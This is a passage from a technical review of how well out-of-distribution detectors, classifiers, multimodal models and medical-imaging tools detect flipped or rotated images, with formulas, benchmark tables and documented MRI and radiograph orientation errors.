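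The main CIFAR-10 result for DISC is an average over horizontal flips, adversarial perturbations, black patches, butterflies and handwritten digits. Its average AUROC was 82.6%, compared with 75.3% for a diffusion detector that used only pixel error. DISC could have reached this average while performing at chance on the flips if it averaged 90.8% on the other four tests. The flips were also horizontal rather than vertical, and the detector of Graham and colleagues scored 50.5% on horizontal flips.

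Any sensitivity to flips must come mostly from the denoiser. Flipping both images leaves the squared error between them unchanged, and the same is true of SSIM with a symmetric window. If denoising a flipped image gave the flipped version of the usual result, these measurements would be identical for both orientations, and adding more of them would not help. They are useful only if the model has learned to treat the two orientations differently.

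### Newer diffusion detectors and the missing test

Javid and colleagues' method, DUO, combines reconstruction error with a measure of the network's sensitivity to small changes. It adds noise to an image, nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions, and records how the features in one intermediate layer respond. The sensitivity score is the strength of the response along its three strongest directions. DUO then standardizes both scores on ID data and takes a weighted average.

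DUO's average AUROC on 12 pairs of datasets was 89.7%, compared with 83.8% for the strongest competitor, EigenScore, and 81.7% for a version of the detector by Graham and colleagues. DUO is also fast, at 0.28 seconds per image. However, the 12 pairs come from testing CelebA, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN against one another, and none compares images with their flipped versions. The additional image benchmarks, including TinyImageNet, larger face photographs and ImageNet, also pair different datasets. DUO's averages therefore don't show whether it can detect a flipped image.

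This is a little surprising, because DUO uses vertical flips during its setup. To choose the layer for the sensitivity score, it flips the ID calibration images vertically and also rotates them by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. It then selects the layer that best separates the originals from the altered copies. The AUROC from this step averages flips with the three rotations and leaves out the reconstruction score. The 90- and 270-degree rotations exchange horizontal and vertical structure, which makes them easier to detect than a flip.

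Using vertical flips to choose DUO's layer may well make the method better at detecting them, but it would also make a later vertical-flip test less independent. Horizontal flips, which the selection step does not use, would be a fairer test of whether the sensitivity to layout carries over to other changes.

### Comparing the methods

On vertical flips of FashionMNIST, the diffusion detector reached 88.6%, the post-hoc prior 86.2% and LPath with two VAEs 87%. These similar scores do not mean that the methods are equally good, because the likelihood baselines differed. Likelihood alone scored 55.5% with the Glow model of Graham and colleagues, 69.5% with the VAE of Li and colleagues, and 83% with the VAE used for LPath, so LPath improved on its baseline by only 4 percentage points.

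The improvements are not directly comparable. The post-hoc prior keeps the VAE and changes only the score, so its gain of 16.7 points can be attributed to the fitted prior. The diffusion detector changes both the model and the score, so its gain of 33.1 points over Glow may reflect either change or both. Testing the diffusion model's own likelihood on flipped images would help separate the two effects.

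The same method can give different results when another group runs it. Graham and colleagues reported 99.0% for their detector trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10, but Javid and colleagues measured 92.2% with a version that ran the network far fewer times. A difference of a few points between papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

The datasets rank more consistently than the methods do. The diffusion detector, the post-hoc prior and LPath all detect vertical flips of FashionMNIST much better than those of CIFAR-10 or SVHN, and the two methods tested on portraits also do well on them. This fits the earlier explanation that a model learns layout most easily when every training image has the same arrangement. The best result among these methods on CIFAR-10 is 65%, which is better than Glow's 50.5% but far below ODIN's 84.2%.

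## Classifiers and pretrained features on flipped images

ODIN uses a classifier's outputs, and it detected vertical flips of CIFAR-10 better than any of the generative detectors did. A classifier has to learn the shapes of horses and ships to recognise them, and an upside-down horse has an unfamiliar shape. But a classifier can also discard information that the labels do not depend on, and many classifiers are deliberately trained to ignore mirroring.

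### Softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores

A classifier's last layer computes one number for each class, the logit $f_c(x)$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

The simplest OOD score is the negative of the maximum softmax probability (MSP), $o_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x)=-\max_c p(c\mid x)$, so an image counts as more abnormal when the classifier is less confident. ODIN uses the same probability, but first divides all the logits by a constant, called the temperature, and alters the pixels very slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence.

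The energy score skips the normalization and uses the overall size of the logits:

$$o_E(x)=-\log\sum_c e^{f_c(x)}.$$

Suppose an upright photograph has the logits (8, 2, 1). Its top probability is 99.7% and its energy is −8.0. If flipping the photograph lowers every logit by 3, the probabilities don't change, so MSP cannot detect the flip. The energy rises to −5.0, which makes the flipped image look more abnormal.

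The Mahalanobis score uses the features $z(x)$ from the layer before the logits. It measures how far they lie from the nearest class average $\mu_c$, relative to the covariance $\Sigma$ of features within the classes:

$$o_{\mathrm{Maha}}(x)=\min_c\,\delta_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta_c,\qquad \delta_c=z(x)-\mu_c.$$

If two uncorrelated features normally have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 in the first adds 0.25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 25. A flip could therefore produce a large distance without changing the predicted class or its probability.

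### DISC's tests of classifier scores

Jaziri and colleagues used these scores as baselines for DISC. Their horizontally flipped CIFAR-10 images scored closer to the normal data than new classes did, whether the score used logits or features. They plotted the AUROC for each of the five kinds of shift but gave numbers only for the average. For ImageNet they did report AUROCs on flipped images, but without stating the direction of the flip. In per cent, the results were:

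| Score | CIFAR-10, average of five shifts | ImageNet, flipped images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Energy | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 48.2 |

The 84.2% for Mahalanobis matches ODIN's result on vertical flips only by coincidence. The averages are high mainly because some of the shifts are easy to detect. On flipped ImageNet pictures, all three scores are close to chance. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, as assumed earlier, 56.4% corresponds to a gap of only 0.23 standard deviations.

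How bad this result is depends on the direction of the flip, which isn't given. A classifier that treats mirrored objects as ordinary ones would be expected to score near 50% on horizontal flips. The same score on vertical flips would be poor, because most photographs show clearly which way up they belong.

Combined scores may hold more information than any single score. Jaziri and colleagues trained a small network to identify which of the five shifts a CIFAR-10 image had undergone. It was right 43.1% of the time using the energy score alone, 70.8% using all the baseline scores together, and 71.3% using DISC's diffusion features. But on ImageNet, the combined baseline scores reached only 33.7%, compared with 62.0% for DISC.

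### Why random mirroring removes the signal

Mirroring each training photograph left to right with a probability of one half leaves its label correct, so the classifier gets a second realistic example of the class without new photographs or labels. Mirroring also keeps the classifier from relying on accidents of the sample, such as most of the training lorries facing left.

The price is that an ideal classifier's probabilities no longer depend on mirroring at all. Write $Gx$ for the mirror image of $x$. In the augmented data, an image $x$ is either an unmirrored original or the mirrored copy of $Gx$, so the probability of the label $y$ is

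$$p_{\mathrm{aug}}(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x,y)+p(Gx,y)}{p(x)+p(Gx)}.$$

Exchanging $x$ and $Gx$ leaves this formula unchanged. A classifier that learned it perfectly would give an image and its mirror image the same probabilities, so MSP would have an AUROC of exactly 50% on horizontal flips. This argument does not apply to the energy or the Mahalanobis distance, because training constrains only the probabilities, and two images can have the same probabilities but different features.

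Random mirroring during training hurts accuracy when the label depends on direction. Suppose a classifier has to separate men's shirts from women's by the side the buttons are on. One picture has a 90% probability of showing a man's shirt, and its mirror image has a 10% probability. If the two pictures are equally common, random mirroring changes the correct answer to 50% for both. Mirroring is common because few classes in the usual benchmarks have this problem. A classifier trained without it may still treat an image and its mirror image alike, since a mirrored car is just as obviously a car.

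Real classifiers are not perfectly invariant to mirroring, and *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) used the remaining differences in their outputs to detect classification errors. The paper computed the KL divergence between a classifier's probabilities for an image and for its mirror image. The divergence was usually small when the classifier was right and larger when it was wrong, especially when somebody had altered the image to fool it. This worked even for classifiers that had seen mirrored images in training, and two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with and without mirroring gave similar results. Bahat and colleagues explain that training rewards the correct label for each version separately, without comparing the two outputs.

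However, their score does not show which version is the original. Suppose a classifier gives two classes probabilities of 90% and 10% for an image, and 60% and 40% for its mirror image. The divergence is 0.23 nats if the test image is the first one and 0.31 nats if it is the second, so the prediction looks unstable in both cases.

Classifiers are rarely trained on vertically flipped images, so training usually doesn't teach them to treat an upside-down horse like an upright one. Their outputs for the two can therefore differ, and a detector such as ODIN can use that difference to identify flipped images.

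### Telling mirrored photographs from originals

Lin and colleagues trained networks to recognise mirrored photographs, and their results show that ignoring mirroring discards real information. They filtered out pictures containing text, which would have made the task too easy. They also trained on random crops, which makes it harder to rely on processing traces near the corners.

Besides shirt buttons, the networks used chest pockets and watches, which most people wear on the left wrist. In photographs taken in front of a mirror, the hand holding the phone was also a cue. The networks were about 80% accurate on portraits, where they used cues such as hair parting and gaze direction.

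This accuracy limits how symmetric such portraits can be. If a classifier judges an equal mixture of originals and mirror images correctly with probability $a$, the total variation distance between the two groups is at least $2a-1$, or about 0.6 here. The best possible detector would therefore have an AUROC of at least about 80% on horizontal flips of those portraits. The seven detectors that Graham and colleagues tested on mirrored CelebA faces all scored about 50%, and symmetry in the subject matter probably doesn't fully explain those scores. The small image size probably contributes, since a watch or a button can disappear at 32×32 pixels.

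The result also makes DoSE's AUROC of 98.5% on mirrored CelebA faces look less plausible. An AUROC that high would require an ideal classifier to distinguish mirrored faces from originals with at least 91% accuracy, while networks trained for the task reached about 80% on larger images. The comparison is not conclusive, because the faces come from different datasets and trained networks are not ideal classifiers.

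### Predicting the transformation

A network can also learn orientation from normal images alone. Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) took each training image and applied 72 known transformations to it, then trained a network to identify which one they had used. Every transformation $T_k$ combines an optional mirroring, one of nine shifts and one of four rotations, and $2\times9\times4=72$. With $n$ training images, the network minimizes the average negative log-probability of the correct answer:

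$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{72\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{72}\log p_\theta\big(k\mid T_k(x_i)\big).$$

To score a new image, the method applies all 72 transformations again and checks how well the network identifies them. A simple version of the score is

$$o(x)=-\frac{1}{72}\sum_{k=1}^{72}p_\theta\big(k\mid T_k(x)\big).$$

The idea is that the network identifies transformations well only for the kind of image it was trained on. The main version of the method first fits a Dirichlet distribution to the network's outputs for each transformation. With one CIFAR-10 class as the normal data and the other nine as anomalies, the AUROC averaged 86.0%.

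Upside-down photographs strongly disrupt the rotation part of this score. If the method turns an upside-down photograph by another 90 degrees, the network receives a picture at 270 degrees and assigns hardly any probability to the correct answer, 90. The other three rotations fail in the same way. The score would therefore separate upright from upside-down photographs almost perfectly when the subject has a clear top and bottom. For a round object or a piece of cloth, the network can only guess the rotation in either orientation, so the score would not separate the two.

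A vertical flip is one of the 72 transformations, because mirroring an image left to right and then rotating it by 180 degrees flips it vertically. The network has therefore been trained to recognise the same change that the test uses. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) left out the mirroring and predicted rotations and shifts with separate outputs, which raised the average AUROC on the same one-class task to 90.1%. Their network is still trained on 180-degree rotations, which differ from vertical flips only by a left-right mirroring. If its training images are also randomly mirrored, some of them are vertically flipped and labelled "180 degrees".

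Neither group used flips as the OOD data. A good result on flips would be almost guaranteed and would be weak evidence that the method detects unfamiliar images in general. The new-class results are more informative because the networks never saw examples of the anomalies. For someone who cares only about wrongly oriented pictures, it is more direct to train a network to distinguish originals from their vertical flips. Its output then estimates the likelihood ratio used in the optimal flip test.

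### CSI and the distance of each transformation

CSI, the detector based on contrastive learning, treats rotated copies of images as outliers. Ordinary contrastive learning makes two altered copies of each image, for instance with different crops and colours, and trains the network to give them similar features and other images different ones. Tack and colleagues built CSI by adding copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and counting each as a different image, so that training pushes its features away from those of the original. A second part of the loss trains the network to identify the rotation.

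To choose which transformation to use, they measured how far each one moves images from the original distribution. They trained a contrastive model without the rotated copies and computed its AUROC for separating transformed CIFAR-10 images from untransformed ones. They also tested each transformation as the source of the outliers in CSI. In the one-class task, the contrastive model without added outliers had an average AUROC of 87.9%. The figures are in per cent:

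| Transformation | AUROC for detecting the transformed images | One-class AUROC with these copies as outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Edge filter | 69.2 | 88.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.4 | 89.3 |
| Blur | 76.0 | 89.2 |
| Covering a patch | 79.5 | 88.5 |
| Rearranging patches | 83.8 | 90.7 |
| Rotation | 85.2 | 94.3 |

Rotation moves images furthest from the originals and also works best as a source of outliers for training. Treating rotated copies as matching versions of the same image instead lowered the one-class AUROC to 76.5%. Training with rotated copies as outliers made detection worse on a texture dataset, where rotated images look the same as the originals.

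The 85.2% for rotation is encouraging for flip detection because this model had no special training on orientation. But two of the three rotations swap horizontal and vertical structure, which a flip does not, so vertical flips might be harder to detect than rotations. Horizontal flips are almost certainly harder, because CSI's contrastive training includes mirrored copies of images and trains the network to give them the same features as the originals.

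### When a detector has seen its test

Many detectors have constants or weights that researchers fit with examples of OOD data, and training on rotations is a mild case of this problem. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much of the resulting gain carries over to other data. In one experiment, they fitted a linear rule to a classifier's features using half of an OOD dataset and tested it on the other half. They then repeated the test with the rule fitted on several other OOD datasets instead. Their baseline is an unfitted score that compares the nearest Mahalanobis distance with the variance of the distances to all classes.

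| ID data | No fitting | Fitted on the same OOD dataset | Fitted on other OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.1% | 98.9% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.8% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

Most of the gain came from recognising the particular dataset. On CIFAR-100, the fitted rule did worse on an unseen dataset than the unfitted score. Similarly, a rule fitted to flipped images would probably achieve an excellent AUROC on flips but give little or no benefit elsewhere.

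Making a small choice with the test data inflates results much less than a full fit does. When Lee and Kang tuned a single constant on the dataset used for testing, the AUROC was too high by only 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 points on CIFAR-100. The diffusion detector DUO is closer to this case than to a full fit, because it uses vertical flips and rotations to choose one layer of its network.

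### Likelihood and distance in pretrained features

Large pretrained networks offer another way around the weaknesses of pixel likelihood. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, pass each image through a frozen encoder and train a small diffusion model on the resulting features $z$. Instead of using the usual bound, they follow the features through the diffusion process and compute

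$$\log p_0(z(0))=\log p_1(z(1))+\int_0^1\nabla\cdot f_\theta(z(t),t)\,dt.$$

The integral adds up how much the process stretches or squeezes the space, as the correction term in a normalizing flow does. The diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 again gave SVHN the higher likelihood when it used pixels, but it ranked the two datasets correctly when it used features from a CIFAR-10 classifier.

On ImageNet, the choice of encoder mattered much more than the choice of score. Scoring images by feature likelihood gave an average AUROC over four OOD datasets of 63.8% with the MAE encoder, 87.2% with DINO and 93.2% with DINOv2. Scoring them by distance to the nearest training features gave 66.6%, 87.3% and 93.1%, respectively. All three encoders were trained without labels.

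Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, reached a similar conclusion with newer models. One of their two detectors is a Mahalanobis distance without class labels, which uses one mean and one covariance for all the training features. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and computes

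$$T(z)=\frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{\kappa(z)},$$

where $s$ is the gradient of the log-density and $\kappa$ measures its curvature. For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, $s(z)=-z$ and $\kappa=d$, so $T$ is $\lVert z\rVert^2/d$, which is close to 1 for typical points. An image is suspicious if its $T$ is unusual for the training data, whether high or low. As the encoders grew, both detectors improved and the gap between them nearly vanished. With the large version of DINOv3, ReSCOPED separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 94.3%, close to the results of models that others had fine-tuned with labels.

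Neither group's main benchmarks include flipped images. The OOD data come from other datasets, such as textures, plants and new object classes. In one of Ding and colleagues' experiments, they are tissue samples containing tumours. The averages above 90% therefore don't show how these detectors would score a photograph and its flipped copy.

Detection of flipped images from pretrained features could plausibly range from chance to very good. Ding and colleagues want pictures with similar content to have similar features, even after a change such as a shift. If an encoder extended this to flips, its features would not distinguish flipped images from upright ones. DINO's training comes close to doing this for horizontal flips, because it rewards similar features for differently altered copies of an image, including mirrored ones. It doesn't use vertical flips, so upside-down photographs may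 well get unusual features.

Even unusual features may push the score in the wrong direction, because the guarantee that a perfect density favours upright images applies to pixels, not features. For example, suppose a single feature varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 for upright photographs but only 0.5 for flipped ones, because the encoder responds more weakly to shapes it cannot recognise. The flipped photographs then lie closer to the training average, and both the Mahalanobis distance and the exact feature likelihood would have an AUROC of about 30%. With many such features, the AUROC would approach zero. ReSCOPED should do better because it flags unusually low values of $T$ as well as high ones, and a typical value here would be 0.25 instead of 1.

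### Do the features contain the orientation?

In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) directly tested whether image features preserve orientation. They took three kinds of image encoder from multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, and rotated photographs or objects in steps of one degree. Two linear formulas, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine, predicted the rotation from the encoders' features with an average error below 3 degrees. The complete models did poorly on questions about the same rotations.

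The formulas were fitted to about 80% of the angles of one picture and predicted the rest. The experiment shows that the features change in a regular way as a picture turns, but not whether one formula would work for new photographs, which a detector would need. The information was also spread over tens of thousands of features, so a Mahalanobis score could miss a change that is small in each feature compared with ordinary variation.

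### Multimodal models on rotated pictures

A multimodal model can use its knowledge of the scene, so one can simply ask it whether a photograph is the right way up. Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, did this with 350 photographs, after removing those whose orientation people could not reliably see. They rotated each by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees counter-clockwise and let the model choose among the four angles. On a subset of 50 photographs, the accuracies without step-by-step prompting were, in per cent:

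| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95 | 57 | 3 | 15 |

GPT-5 correctly identified the orientation of every upright photograph and 81% of the upside-down ones. As a single-threshold detector, it would have an AUROC of at least 90%. With only 50 pictures, the 81% is uncertain by about 5 points either way. The comparison with OOD detectors also favours GPT-5, because it can tell from the question that the picture may be rotated, and the photographs are much larger than CIFAR-10 images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did well on upright pictures mostly because it seldom chose 180 degrees.

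All the models were much worse at telling pictures at 90 degrees from those at 270 degrees than at telling upright pictures from upside-down ones, although both pairs differ by half a turn. The models probably recognise the familiar upright view and its opposite without working out an angle. Niu and colleagues made use of this by rotating each test picture three more times, asking GPT-4o about all four versions, subtracting the added angles and taking a majority vote. This gave an accuracy between 80% and 88% for every orientation. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on rotated photographs raised its accuracy on upside-down pictures to about 80%, but its results at 90 and 270 degrees kept oscillating.

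Newer models can be much more accurate on rotated images. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) reports accuracies of 98.9% for GPT-5.2 and 94.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a two-choice test with photographs rotated by 10 to 90 degrees, where guessing would give 50%. The small open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 52.1%, and a larger version scored 82.1%. GPT-5.2 scored lower on sketches, at 95.6%. The rotations stop at 90 degrees, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the upside-down column above.

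Recognising a rotated picture is also easier than predicting the result of a rotation. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on strings of characters that remain readable after half a turn, as a 6 becomes a 9. Qwen3.5-VL-9B read 96% of the strings correctly in either orientation, but it predicted the rotated reading from the original alone only 2% of the time. The best model reached 6%. The models also failed when they received the strings as plain text, so the difficulty lies at least partly in carrying out the transformation. Some rotated images, such as these strings, are normal images, and no detector should flag them.

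All of these tests use rotations. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) uses mirror flips to study how models answer questions about whether one object is to the left or right of another. The image encoder cuts a picture into patches and attaches a code for each patch's row and column. Reversing only the column codes, without changing any pixels, switched 83% to 95% of the left–right answers in the main comparison but only 4% to 8% of the up–down answers. The models mostly answered as they would have for a mirrored picture. In a second experiment, the pixels were mirrored and the position codes reversed to compensate, and most answers followed the codes instead of the mirrored content.

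A model can therefore answer correctly that the cup is on the left without detecting that the photograph is mirrored. To detect this, it would have to recognise reversed details, such as a watch on the wrong wrist or a shirt buttoned on the wrong side, and questions about relative position do not test for that.

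## Wrongly oriented images in camera and medical systems

Researchers flip benchmark images on purpose, but wrongly oriented images also occur by accident. The best-documented cases come from medical imaging. An MRI file contains a three-dimensional grid of numbers and a header that gives the direction of each axis through the patient's body. If a program drops or misreads the header, the scan can be mirrored, and few people would notice by looking at the brain.

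### Documented errors

Glen, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Beware (Surprisingly Common) Left-Right Flips in Your MRI Data*, checked whether each person's functional and anatomical scans had the same left-right orientation. They found systematic mismatches in all three large public repositories they examined (FCP, OpenFMRI and ABIDE), and the organisations responsible confirmed and corrected them. One of the researchers had first noticed the problem by looking at the data. The causes they list include scanners that stack slices in reverse order, staff who record the wrong patient position, an older file format with no reliable orientation field, and software that ignores the header.

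Nishimaki, Iyatomi and Oishi (2025), in *A Neural Network Approach to Identify Left–Right Orientation of Anatomical Brain MRI*, add that researchers can lose an image's orientation when removing patients' details from the header. They consider such flips very unlikely in hospital systems that keep the original files, where confusing left and right could lead to surgery on the wrong half of the brain.

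Few measured rates of wrongly oriented images are available. *Pipeline for Analyzing Lesions After Stroke (PALS)* (2018) describes a collection of 355 brain scans from 12 research sites, each with a mask marking the damaged tissue. In 30 cases (8.5%), the scan and its mask had different orientations. A program that overlaid the two grids without reading the file headers would put the damage in the wrong place, although the mismatch is not an error if both headers record the orientation correctly.

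The same problem exists on a larger scale. *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* (2025) counted 6,592 scans in RAS orientation, 5,012 in LPS and 3,473 in LAS. Each letter gives the direction of one axis (right or left, anterior or posterior, superior or inferior). Compared with RAS, LAS mirrors the brain from left to right, and LPS rotates every horizontal slice by 180 degrees. All three conventions are valid, but a model that reads the image grid without the header receives some brains flipped or rotated relative to others, sometimes within one dataset.

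Public collections also contain wrongly oriented chest radiographs. For *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging*, Woodland, Altaie and colleagues (2025) picked out 23 images in which the patient's head was not at the top, from 64,373 radiographs in MIDRC, a US repository. They wanted up to 250 images of each kind of anomaly, so misoriented ones were probably rare, but there may have been more than 23.

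### KS(conf) and simulated camera faults

The evidence for ordinary cameras is simulated. *KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2018) gives the example of a camera mounted upside down. The classifier VGG19 correctly recognised skis in a photograph, but labelled the same photograph a shovel after it was rotated by 180 degrees. The paper's method, also called KS(conf), is meant to warn the operator of such changes. It uses only the classifier's confidence in its predicted label, so it works with a commercial system whose internals are hidden.

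When the system is installed, an engineer runs the classifier on images known to be normal and stores the confidences. KS(conf) then converts the confidence of each new image into a rank between 0 and 1, roughly the share of stored confidences that are lower. As long as nothing has changed, the ranks of new images spread evenly over that range. For a batch of $m$ images, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures the largest departure from an even spread:

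$$\mathrm{KS}=\max_t\,\lvert F_m(t)-t\rvert,$$

where $F_m(t)$ is the share of the batch with a rank of at most $t$. Suppose five images have ranks of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.70. Four of the five, or 80%, are at or below 0.35, where one would expect 35%, so the statistic is 0.45.

The threshold depends only on the batch size and the accepted rate of false alarms. For a rate of 1%, it is about $1.63/\sqrt m$ except in very small batches. With five images, the exact threshold is 0.67, so a statistic of 0.45 raises no alarm. With 100 images, the threshold is 0.16, and the same statistic would be overwhelming evidence of a change.

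The fuller journal version, *KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2019), gives results for five classifiers trained on ImageNet. Sun and Lampert calibrated on 50,000 images and applied each fault to another 100,000. The AUROCs below, in per cent, are for detecting single faulty images by their low confidence. The batch size is the smallest tested at which KS(conf) flagged all 10,000 faulty batches, with the threshold set for 1% false alarms.

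| Classifier | HFlip, AUROC | VFlip, AUROC | VFlip, batch size | 180° rotation, AUROC | 180° rotation, batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet25 | 50 | 68 | 300 | 68 | 300 |
| SqueezeNet | 51 | 70 | 100 | 71 | 100 |
| ResNet50 | 51 | 70 | 100 | 70 | 300 |
| VGG19 | 52 | 73 | 100 | 73 | 100 |
| NASNetAlarge | 50 | 62 | 300 | 62 | 300 |

For horizontal flips, no batch size up to 10,000 was enough for reliable detection. Sun and Lampert suspect that the classifiers had seen mirrored images in training, which would remove the signal needed for detection. They note that this insensitivity can be useful, for example when a camera has to film through a mirror.

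Vertical flips and half-turns gave almost identical results, as did rotations by 90 and 270 degrees, which also took batches of 100 to 300 images to detect. Swapping the red and blue colour channels was harder to detect and took 300 to 3,000 images.

A usable alarm would have needed more than a single image. VGG19 reacted most strongly to vertical flips, but the total variation distance between its confidences on upright and flipped images was only 0.34. At a false alarm rate of 1%, any test based on its confidence on one image could therefore detect at most 35% of the flipped images.

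A simpler batch test would raise an alarm when average confidence falls. It should detect vertical flips, which lower confidence. But Sun and Lampert found that it completely missed four of ten unfamiliar kinds of animal, including bobcats, on which the classifiers were more confident than usual. KS(conf) detected all ten because it reacts to any change in the distribution of confidence scores.

### How large a batch has to be

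Batches help because averaging $n$ independent images divides the spread of the scores by $\sqrt n$, while the gap between normal and flipped images stays the same. Under the earlier assumption of normal scores with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of $A$ on single images reaches 95% on batches of

$$n=\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.95)}{\Phi^{-1}(A)}\right)^2,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)\approx1.645$. Applied to the likelihoods that Graham and colleagues obtained from Glow, the formula gives:

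| Dataset | AUROC for one vertically flipped image | Images needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 57.9% | about 70 |
| FashionMNIST | 55.5% | about 140 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.5% | about 17,000 |

The figure for CIFAR-10 is very sensitive to rounding, but it is certainly more than the 10,000 images in its test set. By the same formula, only about ten images would be enough with ResNet50's confidence, which has an AUROC of 70%. Sun and Lampert's batches are larger because they required an alarm on every faulty batch and hardly any on normal ones, which is a much stricter standard than an AUROC of 95%.

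All these numbers hold only if the images are independent, and successive frames from a fixed camera are not. If the scores of any two images in a batch have a correlation of 0.1, a batch of 100 is equivalent to only about nine independent images, and no batch is equivalent to more than ten. That would be enough for ResNet50 but not for Glow, even on portraits. Sun and Lampert acknowledge that their thresholds do not hold for video and suggest calibrating them empirically. Taking one frame an hour would help more than taking 100 frames in a few seconds.

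The calculation also assumes that the fault affects the whole batch. This is realistic for a camera mounted upside down, but not for a folder of scans with one loaded the wrong way. One flipped image among 100 can change the KS statistic by at most 0.01, far below the threshold of 0.16, so the test would not detect it. With VGG19, about half of the batch would have to be flipped to reach the threshold, ignoring random variation.

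An alarm also doesn't identify its cause, since new subjects or a dirty lens can change the confidences as much as a flip can. The 2018 version of KS(conf) therefore shows the operator a few images from the most overfilled range of ranks. If the camera is upside down, any of these images will reveal this.

### Purpose-built orientation checks

Tools built only to detect orientation are the most accurate for a single scan. In *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification*, Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues (2025) trained a network to classify chest radiographs as upright, upside down, turned left or turned right, and to identify the direction in which the X-rays passed through the patient. They developed it on 376,218 images from two public collections, one American and one Spanish, and tested it on 87,510 images from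 a hospital that had contributed to neither.

The rotation accuracy on the external images was above 99.9%, although the paper's discussion section gives 99.3%. The researchers rotated these images at random themselves, so the main result measures recognition of artificial errors. A supplementary test used the hospital's real rotation labels. Radiologists also had to correct real errors in other labels, changing the projection for 3.3% of the chest images at the external hospital and the body part for 3.9% and 12.8% of radiographs at two institutions. These rates show how unreliable the metadata can be, but they are not rates of wrong rotation.

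The gap between 99.9% and 99.3% matters if rotated images are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 radiographs are wrongly oriented. An error rate of 0.1% produces about 100 false alarms, so half of the warnings are correct. An error rate of 0.7% produces about 700, so only one warning in eight is correct. Mitsuyama and colleagues suggest that staff review the flagged images by hand, which would be manageable in either case.

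Left–right flips of the brain are harder for people to see, but a network can detect them accurately. Nishimaki and colleagues trained one on 350 MRI scans, mirroring each with a probability of one half, and tested it on 3,056 others from eight datasets. It was right 99.8% of the time, compared with 96% for the best earlier method. Seven of the eight datasets were new to the network, and the lowest accuracy on any of them was about 99.2%. The flips were again artificial.

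The preparation of these scans is a good model for other flip experiments. In one dataset, technicians had taped a vitamin E capsule to each patient's right temple to mark the side. In another, the capsule was on the left. A network that relied on the capsule would have classified every scan correctly in the first dataset and incorrectly in the second. Nishimaki and colleagues therefore removed everything outside the brain. They also mirrored the scans before the other processing steps, so that the network could not use traces of those steps to tell which scans were mirrored. A map of the network's attention highlighted the area around the right planum temporale, a region involved in language that is usually larger on the left side of the brain.

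An accuracy of 99.8% at telling scans from their mirror images implies a total variation distance of at least 0.996 between the two distributions. Brains look symmetric, but almost every scan contains enough evidence to show whether it has been mirrored. A detector that performs at chance on mirrored brains is therefore failing to use information that the scans contain.

Glen and colleagues solved a related problem, detecting mirrored brain scans, without training a network. Their program aligns a person's functional scan with the anatomical one, mirrors one of the two, aligns them again, and keeps the version that fits better. Comparing the two fits removes most of the variation between people, much as comparing an image's likelihood with that of its flip does. The researchers mirrored about half of 178 human datasets, and the program judged all 178 correctly. It was right on 17 of 19 macaques,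 whose brains are more symmetric, and could not process seven others. The program detects only whether the two scans disagree, so it can't tell which one is wrong, and it misses cases in which both are mirrored.

### General detectors and unknown faults

Woodland and colleagues tested a general OOD detector on misoriented chest radiographs. They trained StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, on 112,120 chest radiographs. To score a test image, they searched for the input that made the network produce the closest match, then measured the remaining difference. The AUROC for distinguishing 23 misoriented radiographs from 1,000 normal, upright frontal views was 78% with squared error and 74% with another distance measure.

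Even this figure may overstate the detector's performance, because it could have responded partly to differences in equipment. Most of the misoriented radiographs came from digital equipment, while most of the other test images came from an older technology called computed radiography. Woodland and colleagues also mirrored images at random during training, so their model should treat a chest with the heart on the wrong side as correctly oriented.

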